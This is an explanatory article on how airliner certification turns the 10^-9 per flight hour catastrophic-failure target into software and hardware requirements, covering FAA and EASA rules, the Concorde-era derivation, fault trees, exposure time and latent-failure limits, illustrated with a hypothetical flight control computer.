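# How aviation safety targets reach software: the 10^-9 per flight hour figure, development assurance levels and DO-178C

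## How airliner systems are certified, and the terms needed

An aviation authority must approve the design of a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it. The approval covers the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls, electrical supply and cockpit displays. The manufacturer must show that any condition that could destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Much of the equipment runs on software, but the manufacturer does not calculate a failure rate for software. Instead, its engineers follow a development process that is stricter when the possible consequences of failure are worse. To understand how a probability target for an aircraft becomes a list of tasks for programmers, readers need to know which documents bind whom, and what engineers mean by a few words they use more narrowly than other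 people do.

### Who approves the design, and what the approval covers

The certifying authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. US law requires the FAA to set minimum standards for the design and performance of aircraft. The standards for airliners are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and EASA's counterpart is CS-25. A manufacturer with an American approval may also ask EASA to validate it. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rulemaking that last revised the American requirements, a design has to satisfy both texts where they differ, unless the authorities grant an exemption or accept an equivalent level of safety. Manufacturers dislike doing the work twice, and after they complained about the draft, the FAA moved its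 final wording closer to EASA's.

The approval is a type certificate, which covers a design rather than an individual aircraft. According to *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, and the regulations with which the FAA recorded compliance. The type design consists of the drawings and specifications, information on materials and manufacturing processes, and the mandatory maintenance limits. The applicant must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it did so, and certify in a statement that this work is complete. The FAA then examines the design and makes its own finding on compliance.

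Which requirements apply depends mostly on the date of application. If a design has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The computer scientist Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that the FAA settles the applicable requirements, called the "certification basis", in consultation with the manufacturer. The manufacturer then proposes a "means of compliance", a plan for satisfying them. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturer or its suppliers do much of the day-to-day checking. Rushby grants that this can look like a conflict of interest, but argues that these engineers know the system better than an outside reviewer could and that the arrangement provides more reviewers.

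Software never receives its own type certificate. In part 21 a "product" is an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, and the authorities approve a program only as part of the product that carries it. A supplier can obtain a separate authorisation for equipment that contains software, but the safety rule for systems applies to equipment as installed, so the aircraft manufacturer still has to account for it. When a supplier wants to reuse old code, EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), has the applicant compare the rigour of the original development with the rigour the new installation needs. The same code can therefore be acceptable in one aircraft and unacceptable in another.

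### Rule, guidance and standard

In the United States, the binding rule is section 25.1309 of the eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards*, which requires that each catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. "Catastrophic" is the worst of five severity classes and means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Hazardous failure conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, must be "extremely remote", and major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins, must be "remote". The section does not include the one-in-a-billion figure. Its only numerical probability is a limit of 1/1000 on certain failures that can stay hidden from one flight to the next.

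EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* also contains the European counterpart, CS 25.1309, which has nearly the same wording. CS 25.1309 applies to a particular aircraft through that aircraft's certification basis. According to EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023), the agency uses each amendment to establish the certification basis for applications received after the amendment enters into force.

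The numbers are in the guidance, which in the United States is an FAA advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular describes one accepted way to show compliance and is not legally binding. A manufacturer may propose a different way, which the FAA undertakes to consider. Following the circular does not guarantee acceptance, since the FAA may ask for more evidence if it learns of circumstances in which the method would not produce compliance. EASA publishes its own version, AMC 25.1309 ("acceptable means of compliance"), and describes the methods in it as "not mandatory".

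Below the guidance come standards that industry bodies write and the authorities recognise. Four of them matter most for airborne computers:

| Standard | Publisher | Subject | FAA circular that recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4754 | SAE International | Development of aircraft and systems | AC 20-174 |
| ARP4761 | SAE International | Methods of safety assessment | AC 25.1309-1B |
| DO-178 | RTCA | Software | AC 20-115D |
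| DO-254 | RTCA | Electronic hardware | AC 20-152A |

A European body, EUROCAE, issues equivalents under its own numbers, so DO-178C, the current software standard, is also ED-12C. These standards are optional too, but under EASA's terms an applicant who departs from DO-178C must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get the agency's approval for the alternative. An applicant who adopts the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level and cannot choose among them.

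The four standards also apply at different levels of detail. According to Rushby, engineers carry out safety analysis under ARP4761 alongside design under ARP4754, working down through systems and subsystems until they reach components whose internals they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for those components and require that they be implemented correctly. Software is one such component, and DO-178 applies from that point.

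### A flight control computer

To illustrate the terms, suppose an airliner has a flight control computer that moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The computer has two channels, each with its own processor and power supply. The command channel reads the pilots' controls and the aircraft's sensors, calculates where the elevator should be, and moves it there. The monitor channel calculates the correct position separately and compares the two results. If they differ by more than a set margin, the monitor disconnects the command channel from the elevator.

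If the computer is disconnected, the pilots keep control through a simpler backup, so its loss is survivable. If the computer stays connected and sends a wrong command, it could put the aircraft into a dive, which the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic.

Under what the FAA calls fail-safe design, engineers must assume that any single element can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The command channel therefore needs a monitor, even if it would fail only once in a trillion hours.

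### Errors, failures and failure conditions

An error is a mistake somebody makes. The FAA's definition covers mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, and wrong actions or omissions by flight crew and maintenance staff. A failure is an occurrence that stops a component, part or element from working as intended. This includes misbehaviour as well as stopping, and Rushby notes that misbehaviour is often more serious. For example, if the flight control computer's command channel stops sending commands, the pilots still have the backup, but if it sends the wrong position, the monitor has to catch it. Both authorities add that an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

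A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people on or near it, and to which one or more failures or errors have contributed. Engineers judge it together with the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. They assign severity classes to failure conditions, not to components, so losing the elevator computer for three seconds at cruising height may belong in a different class from losing it for three seconds just above the runway.

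Suppose a programmer working on the command channel types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in a formula that the computer uses only in one unusual combination of speed and flap setting. That is an error, and it may have no effect for years. When an aircraft eventually reaches that combination, the command channel moves the elevator the wrong way, which is a failure. If the monitor does not disconnect the channel and the nose drops, the aircraft is in a failure condition.

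The FAA defines a latent failure as one that is "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". For example, the circuit that lets the monitor disconnect the command channel could burn out without triggering a warning. The aircraft could then complete a hundred more flights normally, all without the monitor's protection.

### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers also commonly classify failures as "random" or "systematic", according to where they come from. The FAA's circular has no entry for either term, but this distinction is the basis for treating hardware and software differently.

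A random failure comes from wear, stress or chance. When a light bulb burns out, for example, replacing it fixes the problem. Nobody can predict when a particular bulb will fail, but a maker who has run thousands of them can estimate fairly well how many will fail in a thousand hours.

A systematic failure comes from a development error. If the designer of a calendar clock forgets about leap years, every clock of that model will show 1 March on 29 February. No part has worn out, and replacing the clock with another of the same model won't correct the date. The failure occurs whenever its triggering condition recurs, and only then. Software has no parts that wear out, so failures that originate in a program are systematic.

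Engineers traditionally dealt with development errors by testing a system thoroughly enough to find them all. The FAA still accepts this for simple systems. For complex or highly integrated ones, it considers that exhaustive testing may be impossible, either because nobody can determine all the states the system might be in or because there would be too many tests to run. An applicant may then use "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

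### Failure rates and independence

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total hours of operation. If 1,000 units of a component each run for 10,000 hours and 100 of them fail, the rate is 100 divided by 10 million, or 10^-5 per hour. If the rate is a constant λ, the probability that a working unit fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. The probability that this component fails during a five-hour flight is therefore about 5 × 10^-5, or one in 20,000.

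The targets in the guidance use the average probability per flight hour, which applies to a failure condition rather than a component. The FAA defines it as the number of times the condition is likely to occur during the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, analysts usually divide the probability of the condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours.

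An electronic box with a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour falls far short of a target of one failure in a billion hours, so designers combine boxes. The probability that the combined boxes all fail depends on whether their failures are independent. Two failures are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that failures A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A), which equals P(A) × P(B) only when A and B are independent. For example, if the command and monitor channels are both working at takeoff and each fails with probability 10^-5 during a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is 10^-10 when the failures are independent. If one command failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the monitor, the probability of losing both rises to about 10^-7, a thousand times higher, even though each channel still fails with probability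 10^-5.

Applicants therefore have to demonstrate independence. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent of each other. If the two channels shared a power supply, its loss would count as one failure, even if it disabled both channels. A shared program is harder to see on a wiring diagram than a shared power supply. If both channels ran the same code with the same wrong sign in it, the monitor would calculate the same wrong elevator position as the command channel, detect no disagreement, and leave the elevator connected.

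### From severity to evidence

For the flight control computer, the manufacturer first lists the ways in which elevator control can go wrong and classifies each by severity. A wrong command that stays connected is classified as catastrophic, so it must be extremely improbable and no single failure may cause it. To meet both requirements, the designers choose an architecture, here a command channel with a monitor, and use the failure rates of the hardware to calculate whether random failures stay within the probability target. The calculation does not cover errors in the code. For those, the severity and the architecture determine a software level, from A for the most rigorous development to E for software with no objectives to meet, and the level determines which objectives of DO-178C the developers must satisfy. These objectives concern correctness, while the probability target is a rate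 of occurrence, and Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should stand for a lower rate of failure. The applicant finally submits evidence to the authority that the developers met each objective, consisting of plans, reviews, test results, and records that trace every requirement to the code that implements it.

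## Where the figure of 10^-9 per flight hour comes from and what it means

Once a manufacturer has classified a failure condition by severity, it can look up how often the condition may occur. The FAA's 2024 circular gives the limits both in words and in numbers:

| Severity class | Typical effects | No more frequent than | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
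| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | 10^-7 |
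| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 |

The limit falls a hundredfold with each step in severity from minor to catastrophic. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference, and applicants don't have to show by calculation that they meet it. The figure for catastrophic conditions amounts to one occurrence in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

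The verbal terms are defined by the lives of aircraft instead of by hours. Engineers expect a "probable" condition at least once in the life of each airplane. A "remote" one may happen several times across a number of airplanes, and an "extremely remote" one a few times in the combined life of all airplanes of the type. An "extremely improbable" condition is "not anticipated to occur" in that combined life. In August 2024 the FAA added these definitions to its binding regulations as section 25.4, but left the numbers in guidance.

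Each step between classes changes the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred, so it matters where one class ends and the next begins. The FAA takes the "multiple" deaths of a catastrophic condition to mean two or more, but a hazardous condition may also kill a "relatively small number" of people. While drafting the 2024 rule, the FAA proposed a note defining a small number of fatal injuries as one. Airbus, Boeing and others objected that this was too restrictive, and the agency dropped the note. It also rejected a request from Canada's aviation authority to count any death as catastrophic. Applicants have traditionally drawn the line differently depending on the size of the airplane and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept this. A condition likely to kill two or three people could therefore be classed as either hazardous or catastrophic.

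### From automatic landing to Concorde

Early airworthiness requirements specified no failure rates. Tye and Lloyd (1981) recall in *Is it Safe?* that the requirements for each class of system "spelt out some engineering detail" and allowed for failure, somewhat arbitrarily, by calling for a duplicate or a standby. This was workable while systems were simple and mostly self-contained.

*Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) explains that automatic landing equipment had so many connections and dependencies that its safety was no longer obvious, so regulators began to specify a level of safety and leave the designer to demonstrate it. *Aircraft system safety*, a City University thesis, traces the first such target to British companies that asked their aviation authority for reliability requirements in the late 1950s. The authority's statistics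 on landing accidents showed about one accident per million flying hours from all causes and about one per ten million from system failures, so it asked for new systems to fail less than once in ten million hours.

In the 1960s the British authority applied similar reasoning to the whole of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. The FAA sets out the derivation in an appendix to its 2024 circular, and it takes four steps:

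1. Severe accidents from all causes happen at a rate of about 10^-6 per flight hour.
2. About a tenth of them result from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per hour.
3. In a new aircraft, all catastrophic failure conditions of the systems taken together should be no more frequent than that.
4. An aircraft has no more than a hundred such conditions. If they share the allowance equally, each may have 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour.

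According to the FAA, the Concorde standard went only as far as the third step. It gave numbers for the less severe classes but none for an individual catastrophic condition, because under the fail-safe philosophy no single failure should cause one. The authority took the fourth step after finding it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard to show that the total stayed below 10^-7. It wrote the simpler allotment into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national code.

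An earlier European advisory text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets a limit on the total until somebody has analysed all its systems together numerically. With a fixed share, the supplier of a flight control computer can work to 10^-9 without waiting for results from the landing gear or the electrical system.

The thesis gives a slightly different account of the last step, in which Concorde's designers were already working with a hundred conditions and the move from 10^-7 to 10^-9 was a hundredfold improvement in safety. That can't be right if the hundred conditions share one allowance, because a hundred conditions at 10^-9 each still add up to 10^-7. In that case, the last step makes the work manageable but doesn't make the aircraft safer.

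### How the figure entered American guidance

The American safety criteria for systems date from 1970 and were purely qualitative. The FAA added numerical values, mostly the same as the British ones, in AC 25.1309-1 in September 1982. Designers were giving aircraft more and more functions whose failure would be catastrophic, and the FAA says its main objective was to prevent this from raising the probability of a catastrophic accident. The circular classified functions as non-essential, essential or critical.

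A second version, AC 25.1309-1A, replaced it in June 1988. In this version, the FAA used three severity classes (minor, major and catastrophic) and required major conditions to be "improbable", which covered probabilities from 10^-5 down to 10^-9. Because this range was so broad, applicants were supposed to agree with the certification office on an acceptable probability for each major condition. The European authorities harmonised most of their text with the American text but kept a separate hazardous class.

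The United States did not adopt the hazardous class until the FAA published a rule on 27 August 2024, which took effect a month later. The agency gave two main reasons for the rule. Some accidents and incidents had involved a failure that went undetected, and modern systems were much more integrated than those of 1970, so separate requirements for each system might not cover every hazard. The rule applies the same general criteria to engine installations as to other systems, with a few exceptions. It also adds limits on latent failures and makes certain maintenance tasks mandatory.

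The FAA notes that the rule's new definition of "extremely remote" does not apply to the sections on thrust reversers and propeller drag. The term in those sections dates from the 1950s, when it meant what "extremely improbable" means now.

None of these revisions changed the figure of 10^-9. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it judges that systems in service remain acceptably safe. This justification applies to the whole method, including fail-safe design and engineering judgment, and doesn't depend on whether each premise of the derivation was correct.

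### How well the premises hold

The accident rate is the least settled of the historical inputs. According to the FAA, the British authority started from one severe accident per million hours in the 1960s, whereas Vincent starts from roughly four per million worldwide in the 1970s. Both arrive at a limit of 10^-7. On the FAA's account, this limit only preserves past performance, but Vincent presents it as an improvement because a tenth of his figure is 4 × 10^-7.

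Either way, the baseline is about half a century old. If better training and weather forecasts reduced severe accidents from all other causes to 10^-7 per hour, systems that just met their original allowance would cause half of all severe accidents instead of a tenth. To preserve the original proportion, regulators would have to tighten the limit as flying became safer, and they have not done so.

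The FAA describes the share of one tenth as "roughly estimated". The share also depends on how investigators classify accidents, most of which have several causes. If a sensor fails and the crew then reacts wrongly, the accident could count against the system, the crew or both. Still, if the true share had been a fifth, the limit for each condition would have been 2 × 10^-9, a difference that matters little given how loosely engineers apply the limit.

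The assumption of a hundred conditions is weaker, because it doesn't come from accident records. *AMJ25.1309 Change15* states that the number was chosen "arbitrarily". If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total is 3 × 10^-7 and the aircraft misses the goal from which the limit was derived. If it has 20, the total is 2 × 10^-8 and the limit is stricter than necessary.

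It isn't clear what counts as a single failure condition. Vincent says only a few conditions can be catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all cockpit displays while flying on instruments. But many systems can contribute to each of them. A wrong elevator command from the flight control computer is one way to lose control, and a wrong rudder command may be another. An analyst could also list "wrong command, nose up" and "wrong command, nose down" as two conditions, each with its own limit of 10^-9, which would double the computer's total allowance.

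Integration makes failure conditions even harder to count. When the British authority made its assumption, engineers could analyse an aircraft more or less system by system. Now one computer or data network may serve several functions. The FAA warns that failure conditions classified individually as minor or major can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. A list compiled one system at a time may omit these combinations, which then have no probability limit to meet.

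Shared equipment can also lower the total. The probability that at least one of a hundred conditions occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and it is less if some of them can occur together. If one power failure causes five catastrophic conditions at once, adding their probabilities counts the same accident five times. The true total for an integrated aircraft could therefore be above or below 10^-7, and the per-condition method doesn't require applicants to determine which.

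Regulators have kept the assumed figure of one hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and have not tried to find a better estimate. In 1998 an advisory group to the FAA raised the concern that methods designed for conventional systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones. The FAA has responded by adding other kinds of work, including analysis across the whole airplane and development assurance.

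The total probability also depends on how close actual failure conditions come to the limit. *Aircraft system safety* reproduces part of an analysis by the supplier Goodrich, in which the loss of all four direct-current electrical buses, both batteries included, has a limit of 10^-9 and a calculated probability of 5.34 × 10^-11. Nearly 1,900 conditions with that probability would fit into a total of 10^-7. If margins like this were typical, the number of conditions would hardly matter. But this is one result from one supplier, and the same thesis reports that analysts in the industry sometimes "tailored" their results to fit the requirement.

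### What happens in a large fleet

The early British guidance included a check of whether the numerical target matched its verbal description. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the check from a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye. They imagined a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 300,000 hours. At a total rate of 10^-7 per hour, one of the hundred catastrophic conditions would occur about once in 33 years. They considered this close to "virtually never".

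Fleets are much larger now. Ladkin reports 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and more than 11,000 deliveries of the 737. If those 787s flew as much as Lloyd and Tye's aircraft, they would log 3.3 million hours a year. With a hundred failure conditions, each at the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, one of them would occur somewhere in the 787 fleet about every three years.

Now suppose that the airliner with the flight control computer sells well. The manufacturer builds 5,000 of them and each flies 60,000 hours, so the type accumulates 3 × 10^8 flight hours. The expected number of occurrences is the probability per hour multiplied by the hours:

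- for one failure condition at the limit, 10^-9 × 3 × 10^8 = 0.3
- for a hundred such conditions, 100 × 0.3 = 30

For a single condition, such as the wrong elevator command that stays connected, the probability of at least one occurrence in the life of the fleet is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, if occurrences are independent. Most people would probably accept, if reluctantly, that "not anticipated to occur" describes such an event. The FAA may also accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. The expected number of occurrences is then 0.9 and the probability of at least one is 59%, so the event is more likely than not.

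At 3,000 hours a year the aircraft fly for 20 years, so thirty catastrophic events would mean three every two years. This is formally consistent with the definition, because "extremely improbable" applies to each condition separately. The manufacturer could truthfully say that any given condition on the list probably won't occur, and still expect thirty catastrophic events across the whole list.

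It doesn't contradict the derivation either. At the old rate of 10^-6, the same fleet would have about 300 severe accidents from all causes. The British authority attributed a tenth of such accidents to systems, which gives thirty. But the derivation limits a rate, whereas the definition limits a count. The two nearly agree for Lloyd and Tye's hundred aircraft but not for 5,000, because the limit of 10^-9 is the same for both fleets.

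Where the 10^-9 figure and the verbal definition conflict, the FAA gives priority to the definition. The FAA says the term is meant to describe a condition so unlikely that nobody anticipates it on any airplane to which the standard applies. Since the agency judges one application at a time, in practice it asks for a "sufficiently conservative showing" that covers all airplanes under the type certificate. Meeting 10^-9 is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the condition can happen. The FAA therefore has grounds to ask for more from the maker of a very large fleet, but it hasn't published a stricter number for such fleets.

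### What the number measures

The figure is an average per flight hour for one failure condition, in this case a wrong elevator command. Either channel of the flight control computer may fail far more often than 10^-9 per hour, provided that wrong elevator commands stay within that limit.

Averaging could hide a risk concentrated in a short part of the flight. Suppose a failure condition matters only during landing, and the typical flight lasts ten hours. Spreading the risk over the whole flight would turn a probability of 10^-8 per landing into 10^-9 per hour. The FAA doesn't allow this for conditions tied to a particular phase. It applies the requirement per flight, so the limit stays at 10^-9 for each landing. Long flights can also need separate treatment. If a slow leak would be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one, the analyst has to model a more representative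 flight.

The phrase "on the order of" is there because the input data are rough. In 1988 the FAA acknowledged that component failure rates are not precise enough to give accurate probabilities for failure conditions. Under the 2024 circular, exceeding the target by a factor of three may be acceptable for extremely remote and extremely improbable conditions, and by a factor of two for remote ones. A calculated 3 × 10^-9 can therefore pass, and the FAA may accept a larger excess case by case. Analysts are also supposed to be more conservative because of the uncertainty.

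A calculation that meets the limit is "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. The FAA intends numbers to supplement engineering judgment, which may be enough on its own for very simple and conventional equipment. *Aircraft system safety* describes how the British team working on Concorde worried about becoming "probability happy", so absorbed in failure probabilities that they could overlook basic questions about how the systems performed and interacted.

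The FAA also says that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. British regulators derived the number from an accident rate, but the calculation covers only what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" contributors. It includes no probability for pilot error, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify. It also assumes that the manufacturer builds the airplane to the approved design and that the airline operates and maintains it by the approved procedures. When a door plug broke away from a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, a simple manufacturing or maintenance error had endangered the flight, according to Downer in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. The plug was part of the structure, not a system, but the calculation would also exclude an equally simple error in assembling a system.

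For the same reason, nobody can confirm or refute the figure just by dividing an airliner's accidents by its flight hours. A better check would compare each assumption in the safety analysis with what happens in service, but Vincent writes that no systematic process does this over the life of an aircraft type. The authorities may revisit the original analysis after an accident or incident, and he argues that such reviews should be continuous, using the operational data that newer aircraft record.

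### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Fail-safe design rules out single catastrophic failures whatever their probability, so the British authority did not apply its 10^-9 figure to them. The FAA took the same position in its guidance, writing in 1988 that, in general, it could not accept a condition resulting from a single failure as extremely improbable. It added that even an extensive record without the failure "can never be enough".

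Engineers can estimate a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour from ordinary service records. To observe a rate of 10^-9 for one part, they would need records covering billions of hours, and by then the design would be long out of date. If two parts fail independently, engineers can calculate the very low probability that both fail from rates they can measure.

Until 2024, section 25.1309 required only that catastrophic conditions be extremely improbable. A 2024 amendment added a separate requirement to the section that no single failure cause such a condition.

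The same rulemaking created a requirement on how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian authority argued that it should exclude single failures that the applicant had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing agreed with including all single failures. The FAA refused to exclude any, saying that it doesn't accept single failures as extremely improbable and that excluding them would reduce safety. The equivalent European requirement doesn't explicitly mention single failures, which the FAA lists as a significant difference between the two standards.

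The bar has exceptions. An applicant may set aside a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur, but the FAA forbids probabilistic methods in making that argument. The agency may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in extremely remote operating or weather conditions. Separate requirements cover some other failures. For example, designers cannot always provide a second barrier against an engine rotor that bursts through its casing.

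None of these exceptions removes the need for a monitor on the flight control computer, because electronic channels fail. The manufacturer still has to work out how often a wrong command and a failed monitor will occur on the same flight.

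## How the figure is divided among equipment with fault trees

The limit of 10^-9 per flight hour applies to a failure condition of the whole aircraft, but the manufacturer buys computers, sensors and actuators from many suppliers, and each supplier needs a figure for its own equipment. Engineers work out these figures in a series of safety assessments. In the functional hazard assessment, they list the failure conditions and classify their severity. In the preliminary system safety assessment, they divide each limit among the parts of a proposed design and decide which parts must be independent of each other. In the final system safety assessment, they check whether the finished design meets the divided limits and the independence requirements.

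The FAA draws the sequence as a V, with analyses of proposed designs on the left and those of final designs on the right. At the end, an aircraft-level assessment combines the results for all systems. The detailed methods are in SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the current edition of ARP4761, which first appeared in 1996. The standard does not cover security threats, and it refers readers to other documents for aircraft already in service.

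### The functional hazard assessment

Engineers begin this assessment early in the design and update it as the design develops. They take each function of the aircraft, such as controlling pitch, and ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned. They don't need to know yet which equipment will perform the function.

For the flight control computer, they might list three failure conditions:

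- The computer disconnects with a warning, and the pilots fly on with the backup. This adds to their work, so the engineers classify it as major, with a limit of 10^-5 per hour.
- The computer and the backup both stop, and the pilots lose control of pitch. This is catastrophic.
- The command channel sends a wrong position and stays connected. This "undetected wrong elevator command" is also catastrophic, with a limit of 10^-9 per hour.

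The classification of the first condition depends on the pilots' response. The FAA lets the analyst assume, in effect with a probability of 1, that the pilots will successfully take a corrective action if they would recognise the failure and the action would not overload them. The applicant has to support this assumption with the judgment of pilots and human factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests in complex situations. The FAA also expects engineers to consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all.

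The severity of a failure condition determines how much analysis it needs. For a minor condition, a review of the design and installation is usually enough. For a major one, the applicant may be able to cite similar equipment with a good service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions need a detailed analysis, usually with numbers, unless the installation is very simple and conventional or closely matches one already approved.

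### Gates and budgets

To divide a limit among equipment, engineers usually draw a fault tree. They put one failure condition at the top and work down to the failures that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, advises analysts to identify only the immediate causes at each step. If an analyst explains "no output from the computer" by "no input to the computer", the tree will omit the case in which the input arrives and the computer itself fails. The handbook's "No Miracles" rule also forbids analysts to assume that a second, unexpected failure happens to block the first.

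Gates connect each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, the event occurs only if all the causes occur. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the analyst adds the probabilities. Adding gives a slight overestimate because it double-counts cases in which two causes occur together, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

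A fault tree for the undetected wrong elevator command could look like this. The flight control computer's failure rates, shares and test intervals are invented for this example.

- **Undetected wrong elevator command** (AND)
  - Command channel sends a wrong position (OR): 10^-5 per hour
    - Processor fails: 6 × 10^-6
    - Input circuit fails: 3 × 10^-6
    - Output circuit fails: 1 × 10^-6
  - Monitor has failed latently and cannot disconnect the channel (OR): 10^-6 per hour
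    - Disconnect relay sticks: 6 × 10^-7
    - Comparison circuit fails: 4 × 10^-7

A "minimal cut set" is a set of failures that together cause the event at the top of the tree, none of which can be left out. This tree has six, each pairing one of the three command failures with one of the two monitor failures. No cut set consists of a single failure, so the design seems to satisfy the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

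The same hardware produces a different tree for a different failure condition. Suppose the monitor fails at 10^-5 per hour, and nine out of ten of its failures disconnect a healthy command channel instead of staying latent. The computer then disconnects whenever the command channel errs or the monitor trips needlessly. An OR gate joins these events, so their rates add to 10^-5 + 9 × 10^-6 = 1.9 × 10^-5 per hour. That is nearly twice the limit for a major condition, and it passes only because the FAA may accept a factor of two at this level. Stamatelatos and colleagues show the same effect with two valves in series. Water stops if the source fails or either valve blocks it, but water flows when it shouldn't only if the source and both valves fail.

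In the preliminary assessment, engineers work backwards through the tree from the limit on the top event, 10^-9 per hour, to a pair of figures whose product is no larger. For example, they could allow the command channel to err at 10^-5 per hour if the probability of a dead monitor stays below 10^-4. They could also require 10^-6 per hour from the command channel and accept 10^-3 for the monitor. The figures they choose become requirements for the suppliers. Multiplying the figures is valid only if the two failures are independent, so the engineers also require separate processors, power supplies and wiring routes.

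### Exposure time

The monitor's budget is a probability, not a rate, because a latent failure persists. If the disconnect relay sticks, the monitor stays useless until somebody tests it. The FAA uses "exposure time" for the period between when an item was last known to work and when it is next known to work.

Suppose mechanics test the monitor every T hours and repair it if it has failed. The probability that it is dead is zero just after a test and grows to about 10^-6 × T just before the next one. The average is 10^-6 × T/2, which agrees with the formula that Stamatelatos and colleagues give for standby equipment. The command channel errs at 10^-5 per hour, so the average rate of undetected wrong commands is

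10^-5 × 10^-6 × T/2 = 5 × 10^-12 × T per hour.

The two failures count here only if the monitor fails first. If the command channel errs while the monitor is still working, the monitor disconnects it, and a later monitor failure does no harm.

| Test interval T | Average rate per hour | Compared with 10^-9 | Probability of a dead monitor just before a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 5 × 10^-9 | Fails | 10^-3 |
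| 500 hours | 2.5 × 10^-9 | Within the factor of three the FAA may accept | 5 × 10^-4 |
| 100 hours | 5 × 10^-10 | Passes | 10^-4 |

The electronics are the same in all three rows. The manufacturer improves the result tenfold by asking airlines to test the monitor ten times as often.

The result for 500 hours depends on which FAA method is used. The general method averages the probability over the flights in the interval, which produces the factor of one half. The FAA's worked example for latent failures uses the full interval instead. That gives a rate of 5 × 10^-9 at 500 hours, which fails, and exactly 10^-9 at 100 hours. A manufacturer that wanted the 500-hour interval would therefore need the FAA to accept both the average and the factor of three.

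The calculation also assumes that the test finds every latent failure. Suppose it misses one in ten. These missed failures occur at a rate of 10^-7 per hour and remain for the rest of the aircraft's 60,000-hour life. The average probability that the monitor has such a failure is then 10^-7 × 60,000/2, or 3 × 10^-3. Multiplied by 10^-5, this adds 3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is thirty times the limit, and testing more often does not reduce it.

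### The limits on latent failures

An average over the fleet can hide a few aircraft that are in much greater danger than the rest. With a test every 1,000 hours, the monitor is failed for one flight hour in 2,000 on average. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, two or three would have a failed monitor at any given time without their crews knowing. The rate of catastrophic failure for each of these aircraft would be 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times the limit.

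For this reason, the rule that the FAA adopted in 2024 includes separate requirements for any catastrophic condition that results from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The applicant must show that:

- it is impractical to make the design tolerate a further failure;
- once one latent failure is present, the catastrophic condition is still "remote", or about 10^-5 per hour;
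- the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1/1000.

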